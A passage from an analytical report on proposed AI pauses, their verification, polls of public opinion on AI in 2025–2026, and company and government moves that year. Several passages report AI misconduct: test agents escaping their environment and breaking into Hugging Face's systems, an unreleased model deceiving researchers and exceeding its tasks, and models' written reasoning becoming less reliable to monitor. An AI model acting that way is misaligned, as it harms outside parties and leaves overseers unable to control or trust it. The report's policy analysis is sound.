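Treating public concern as a rise in *C* has a further problem. Almost everyone already agrees that human extinction would be terrible. Governments that keep racing mostly doubt that it will happen, but the model fixes the chance of disaster at 15% for everyone. If a government thought the chance was 1% and racing gave it the same advantage in speed, the minimum cost in the example would rise from 1.6 to about 38. So persuading governments that disaster is likely may matter much more than persuading them that it would be bad. A warning sign that both countries' technical advisers accepted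 could persuade them of this without changing public opinion.

### Cheating, better algorithms and cheaper computing

Supporters of a deal think inspectors could watch most AI development, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Plan A estimates that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips using sales records and inspections, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo adds that if a small secret project could get there in two years, the far larger legal projects could probably do so in a few months.

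That comparison helps only if the legal projects may go ahead when they detect a threat, and doing so could restart the race the deal was meant to prevent. The estimates are also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis significantly.

Smuggling could spoil a deal even if neither side intended to cheat. American export controls have encouraged traders to smuggle chips into China, so the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. If it could not account for them, American officials might suspect a hidden project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

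Better algorithms are harder to inspect than chips. According to the draft agreement, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the draft's lower limit of 10²² FLOP could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little over four years. Sudden advances are also possible. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

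For this reason the draft would ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. It says governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and investigators could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But governments would be policing ideas that a researcher can develop on paper. Alexander thinks stopping such progress entirely might require authoritarian measures, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. The draft allows for a halt of several decades, on the grounds that alignment probably can't be solved quickly.

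If computing became cheaper, more parties would have to agree to a pause. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous system, two governments could no longer guarantee a pause by monitoring each other. If a long deal let companies keep building data centres and then failed, more computing power would be available, so the race that followed would be faster than the one the deal had interrupted.

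Plan A would guard against this by letting each government destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed, either through remote switches in the chips or because the buildings stood in other countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying these centres would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at a site near Washington. But the threat would work only if each government believed that its rival would carry it out and could not disable the switches first.

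### How a pause would end

Countries that agree to stop also need to agree on when to start again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mostly set rules for a single country that wants to leave.

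A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the pause preparing to race as soon as it ended. Conditions based on progress in safety would fit the purpose of the pause better but be harder to judge. The draft agreement suggests several, including an alignment field with years of proven success and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. A council of experts could decide whether scientists had met these conditions. But governments might not accept its judgement, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

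Finke recommends combining the two approaches. Governments would agree to a fixed period and start by setting up a new organisation, which would use that time to work out the conditions for resuming. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that length because the fastest-built large AI data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

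But if either the United States or China gave notice, the pause would probably end for both. A pause from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Leaders could perhaps begin such a pause while most voters were paying little attention, but they would find it much harder to continue for a decade if voters came to blame it for a lack of new medicines or for falling behind a rival. Public support may therefore matter more for keeping a pause than for starting one.

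## 2025 and 2026: what people in different countries think about AI

If a pause has to last for years, it matters how many people are already worried about AI and what worries them. Americans are much more negative about AI than they were in 2021, but most of that change happened by 2023. People in several large Asian and African countries remain fairly hopeful. Polls show broad support for regulating AI and, in the United States, for developing it more slowly. There is much less evidence that people rank AI among their most pressing concerns, or that Americans and Chinese want other countries to have a say in their own countries' AI rules.

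### The United States

Pew regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Pew changed the wording slightly after 2021, which may explain a little of the rise. The share has hardly moved since 2023, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were mainly excited. Concern is common in both parties, at 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

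In a March 2026 phone poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said it would do more good. A series of warnings, incidents and resignations at AI companies followed, and AI risk got far more attention. In late September, the figures were 53% and 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The March poll alone had a margin of error of nearly three points, so the two results are practically the same. People may have thought about AI more often, or cared about it more, without changing their minds about whether it was good for them.

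In the September poll, 38% of respondents were also very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That total of 73% doesn't establish an upward trend from 2023, when 43% of Americans told another pollster that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The questions differed, and it is easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it might end the human race.

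Quinnipiac found that more respondents feared misuse of AI than loss of control. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but fewer want them to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% of respondents said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping, although most people in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, 64% of respondents told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

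AI use has grown despite these worries. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, though about half never used any chatbot.

### How the question changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys with different wording. Two of them show how much a middle option can matter:

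| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The negative share is nearly the same in both, but the positive share is 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's. This suggests that many people who would choose Pew's middle answer lean towards optimism when they have to pick a side. The questions also measure different attitudes, since a person can be worried about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Both surveys are good, so someone can make Americans look either hostile to AI or divided about it by choosing which one to cite.

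The answer options matter just as much in questions about stopping AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop, but the question was about "powerful AI systems" and people could choose to slow down instead. The 58% is closer to what a treaty on superintelligence would require, but it comes from a single poll by a public affairs firm.

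Survey respondents tend to agree in very large numbers with statements that sound reasonable. In Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% of British adults agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". That statement is about rolling out products, so the result is only weak evidence of whether people think companies should stop building more capable models.

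The way pollsters find people can distort results even more than the wording. All five surveys in Roser's comparison found people by dialling random phone numbers or by recruiting a panel mostly through random addresses. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels that anyone can join, and some members click through carelessly to collect a reward. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

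### The rest of the world

Americans are among the most worried people in the world. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report Pew's results from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% were equally both. Some of the countries differed greatly:

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Heard a lot about AI |
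| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

The low figures for India and South Korea mean different things. Most South Koreans had mixed feelings, while about a quarter of Indians gave no answer and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. The median also gives Greece as much weight as India, which has well over 100 times the population. Weighting the 25 countries by population would lower the mainly concerned share to about 30%.

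A newer survey by the research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said they were anxious about AI "taking control". People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better. People in Nigeria were the most optimistic, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

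Brazil is therefore one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey and one of the most hopeful in Public First's. The likelier explanation seems to be that many Brazilians find AI unsettling in daily life but still expect it to make the country richer, though they may have changed their minds within a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar mixture worldwide. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, and the share who said the products made them nervous rose to 52%.

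Ipsos (2026), whose latest annual survey covered 32 countries, says attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023. That matches the American trend. Britain is a partial exception. ONS (2026), the national statistics office, found that the share of adults who did not expect AI to benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026. The share who did expect to benefit barely changed, so most of the new pessimists seem to have previously had no view. The change in mood is real but gradual, and it concerns personal benefit rather than catastrophe.

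### China

Neither Pew's survey of 25 countries nor Public First's survey of 15 included China, although most proposals for limiting AI depend on it. The best recent evidence is an experiment from December 2025, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China.

Participants saw pairs of imaginary regulations and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or the companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose regulations that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation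 first about 44%. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference.

Chinese participants agreed about as strongly as British and American ones that AI needs regulation. They leaned slightly towards safety, but the difference could have been due to chance. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, so interest in sharing control was lowest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most.

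The Chinese sample has important limits. A survey company recruited it online and matched it to the population by age, gender and education, but it was not a random sample, and people who take online surveys probably use technology more than other Chinese people do. Some participants may also have been careful about what they said. Agreeing that AI needs regulation is safe in China because the government already regulates it, so the result doesn't show whether people would support a limit their government opposed. The experiment also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not superintelligence. It is decent evidence that educated Chinese internet users are not hostile to regulation, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they fear losing control of AI or whether their leaders would care about that fear.

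The experiment also compared highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This group still put safety first, but less strongly. If decision-makers resemble this group, changing the mood among the elite may be harder than changing it among the public, even though the elite is far smaller.

### What people think of without a prompt

In 2024 researchers asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any answers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The question itself prompted people to think about extinction. The survey is also two years old, and the share naming AI could well be higher now, after the warnings of 2026.

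AI experts' answers also depend on whether the question makes them choose a single greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as theirs. This is compatible with the surveys in which more than a third of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher, because a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

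*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing human extinction in general. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. The paper also found that reasoned arguments did little to change people's priorities. Campaigners who convinced the public of a 10% risk might therefore win sympathy but fail to make prevention seem urgent.

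### What moves people to act

Several groups have tested which messages about AI lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

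Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, got a similar result from a larger trial in March 2026. The lab had sought funding for such experiments in a proposal called *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage was the most effective topic. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms happening now.

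Events outside the laboratory fit this pattern. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, held its largest protest up to then in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. A petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The difference is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it because signing a petition is much easier than marching.

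Changing people's opinions may not be a good way to get them to act, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments in which 14,779 people talked to AI models that tried to persuade them. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so a campaign that needs signatures could choose the wrong message if it relies on a poll of whose minds changed.

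Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should focus on everyday harms, because this would make AI a more important political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This might work for independent audits or incident reporting, which are useful against many harms. It is much less likely to work for a ban on superintelligence, because a person who signs a petition against a data centre that might raise local electricity bills could be happy for the company to build it somewhere else.

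Choosing between messages is also less necessary than this debate implies. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. And a message that doesn't interest most people may still recruit a small, committed minority, and such a minority changed the naming conventions in Centola's experiment.

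### The 2026 midterms

AI became a campaign issue in the United States in 2026, mainly because of data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites an analysis showing that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Republicans were even more negative than Democrats. Candidates complained about electricity costs, land, water and the small number of jobs. Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that by August the opposition had "transformed the midterm election landscape".

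Opposition to data centres probably decided votes in some local races. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes a Republican primary near Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 where residents were fighting a $6 billion data centre. Campaigners drove neighbours to the polls, and the winner had criticised how officials communicated about the project. Several rivals had taken no public position on it.

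Alex Bores, who campaigned for AI safety regulation, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a fund backed by technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation, had raised more than $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races. The spending also made AI more visible to voters, which may not have helped the donors. One primary can't show whether voters rejected Bores's views on AI, preferred his opponent for other reasons or saw more of the other side's advertising.

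There is little sign that AI decided the national result in November 2026, when the Republicans lost. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) emphasises voters' exhaustion with Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, but they did not necessarily choose a senator for that reason. Some candidates may still have lost votes because of AI's effect on electricity prices, which voters would have counted as part of the economy.

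### On board with what?

Soares thought the work that could save humanity would be much easier once the whole world broadly supported it. In all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, including China, the average participant already agreed that AI needs rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development.

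But many Americans also want their country to win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Those who thought China was ahead outnumbered those who thought the United States was ahead by three to one. Americans can have both a slowdown and the lead only if China slows down too. They held similar views about nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when majorities supported continued testing but also supported a test ban that bound the Soviet Union.

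That might make American voters more willing to accept a deal with China than a pause by the United States alone. People elsewhere may be harder to convince that those two governments should run a treaty their own countries would have to obey. Across the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

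Soares worries most that people would lose control of superintelligence, and the world is furthest from agreeing that nobody should build it for this reason. A majority of American voters may already oppose building it, but no comparably good survey covers this question in India, Nigeria or China, where many people have heard very little about AI. Even in the United States, people worry more about how others will use AI than about what AI will do by itself.

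## June to December 2026: what companies and governments did

Americans' opinion of AI hardly changed between March and September 2026, but during those months the companies that build the most capable models began publicly asking for a way to slow down. Governments responded mostly with talks and voluntary promises. The few binding limits came from the US government and covered the release of models rather than their training.

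### Anthropic's warning in June

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors with little human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The fear is that each generation would build the next one faster than people could check it.

Much of the evidence came from inside Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems. Favaro and Clark also described 129 occasions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It was better 51% of the time for the best model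 of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that the models are improving, but not that they match a good researcher.

Some critics thought the warning was premature. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because the evidence was mostly about faster programming under human supervision. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

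Anthropic did not pause or promise to, but it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It thought that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead and little else would change. A real pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. This position was consistent with the company's decision in February to drop a promise to pause on its own. Five days after the warning, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

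### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

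A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need more time. But they said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

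The signatories wanted a pause to be possible later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement sets no limit on training, gives no date and does not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

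People who disagreed about many other things supported that modest request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

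In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi defends the statement's vagueness, arguing that a word like "stop" would have put off many signatories. He also reproduces a line-by-line criticism by Nate Soares, who was glad that the statement existed but thought it understated the danger. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He particularly objected to the promise of "security measures", which he thought would be useless against a superintelligence.

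The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. But most employees did not sign. One count compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
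| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares probably understate how worried the researchers were, because the totals seem to include sales staff, lawyers and others who do not work on models. Senior scientists signed at a much higher rate. Still, nearly half the signatures came from one company, which had called for the same thing in June.

The statement may have mattered most because it let its signatories and their employers learn one another's views. In Kuran's model, people hide a view until they expect enough others to express it openly. An OpenAI researcher who privately wanted a slowdown could now see that the chief scientists of two rival companies were willing to prepare for one. A reader of Zvi's article who sometimes talks to policymakers thought the statement would help them too, because public signals from credible people give them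 political cover.

### The warnings and departures of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time, on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until industry-wide safety standards were in place. He wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

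One of Pachocki's reasons was that OpenAI had relied heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, and had found in tests that this was becoming less reliable. But he also saw a strong argument for continuing, because he thought the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Although he considered the race to develop AI dangerous, he wrote that OpenAI was working towards automated research because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

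Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic the same week. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were stuck in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

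Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving such warnings for years. Coxon's post still had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, so it was hard to accuse him of advertising for the company.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports, the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

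OpenAI showed real restraint by withholding a finished model without waiting for its competitors, but it gave up fairly little. It had released three other models that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Withholding a finished model delays its use by customers but does not stop the company from training the next one. The July training pause came closer to what supporters of a slowdown want, though it covered only part of OpenAI's work, and the company released a major model about six weeks after disclosing the incident.

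### Scoring the 2023 forecasts

In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, Soares wrote that the world would look very different to him if people like Altman, Amodei and Musk were saying that regulators should shut them down along with everybody else. Oliver Habryka gave about a 35% chance that those three would say so within two years. Soares expected them to answer "but china", though he said some might support a single worldwide project that could take its time.

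The two years ended in late 2025 without the three men saying it. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Habryka's 35% forecast therefore scores 0.35² ≈ 0.12, where zero is perfect and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. He did reasonably well by this measure, although a single forecast is weak evidence of anyone's judgement.

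With an extra year, the forecast would have been closer to correct, but still not fully correct. In July 2026 Amodei signed a request for tools to slow everyone down, and Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", but neither asked a regulator to shut his company down. Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, was the only leading American developer conspicuously missing from the signatures, according to Zvi.

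These statements fit well with a distinction Soares made in 2023. He thought a company leader might well say that going slower sounded good if the whole world coordinated, without believing that humanity needed a completely different approach. "Pacing" also means nearly the same as the international speed limit he expected. But he told Habryka he would be a little surprised, "but not terribly", if governments took the danger as seriously as he did within three years, and that period ended in November 2026 without their doing so.

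The two also disagreed about whether the three leaders would eventually see something that scared them into stopping in time. Habryka put the chance at about 40% if each were in charge of the world's only AI project. Soares thought it less likely, because people who dismiss their first two alarms tend to stop noticing later ones. The forecast can't be scored, since nobody is in charge of such a project. OpenAI's behaviour gives both views some support, because the July incident frightened the company into pausing some of its work, but the race continued.

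### Bessent's objection and the talks with China

On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent's objection is a good argument against an American pause that China does not join. But Anthropic and the July signatories had asked for a slowdown that several countries would adopt together and could verify. His objection defeats that proposal only if China would refuse a mutual deal or would cheat without being caught. He may believe both. His second remark suggests a further disagreement, because someone who thinks losing to China is the worst outcome is probably not very afraid of losing control of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' two-country model, a government with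 those beliefs would race even if its rival paused.

Less than three weeks later, at a summit in Washington from 24 to 26 September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the danger and a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the White House's name for all AI, and both governments agreed to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to reveal. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

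The American side did not want the talks to lead much further. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that in October the US and Chinese governments were discussing whether Trump and Xi's next meeting could produce cooperation on AI. The two met in Shenzhen in November, alongside the annual APEC summit. A week earlier, Bessent announced that the meeting would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing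 advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Sharing testing methods would be useful, but it would not restrict what either country builds. According to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), the summit ended with a joint document called the Shenzhen Outlook, and the Trump–Xi talks did not change tariffs.

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963 and signed a nuclear test ban less than two months later, so a communication channel can come shortly before a real limit. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments had not started to negotiate a limit on AI training.

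The UN offers a much larger forum with even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence about AI without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. Neither deals with military uses or can bind a government. The United States opposed the panel's appointment. If researchers ever agree on a warning sign that AI is becoming uncontrollable, the panel could help persuade governments other than the United States and China to take it seriously, but its usefulness would depend on those two countries trusting it.

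### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

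The Accord includes SpaceX, which was missing in July, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that would need tracking in a slowdown. The Accord could make a later agreement easier, because governments cannot verify a pause without people who know how to inspect an AI company. The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards exist, so it is unclear what they will check at first. A company can also leave a voluntary commitment when competition makes it hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February.

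OpenAI's position on audits shows why it matters whether a promise is voluntary. Axios reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who lost his primary in June, accused AI companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. By December, OpenAI had promised the White House it would hire an auditor. The company may have changed its mind, or it may prefer an audit that no legislature can define or enforce.

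### Binding limits and a proposed ban

An administration that opposed a pause imposed the year's strongest limits, and did so before the September warnings. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Over June and July, the government restricted several new models. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. She describes a process with few rules and little transparency.

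These orders show that the American government can, within days or weeks, stop a leading company from releasing a model without a new law or treaty. But the orders were narrow. Officials were worried about security and who could use the models, and the restrictions did not prevent either company from training more capable ones. The government lifted the suspension of Anthropic's models before the end of July.

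In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill that would go much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development in the meantime. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the field. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

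The narrower ban addresses something close to what worried the July signatories, and it might win support from people who would never vote to pause the whole industry. But Trump will be president until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A US-only ban would also face Bessent's objection, unless it helped persuade China to do the same.

Companies that agree to slow down without a law requiring it risk breaking US antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had urged these companies to coordinate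 their pace, which is very close to what the subscribers later sued over. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The subscribers may well lose, because speaking in favour of a slowdown is very different from agreeing on one. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for these talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawsuit adds friction to coordination, but it would matter much less if the government ordered the slowdown, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

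### Fear, incidents and public attention

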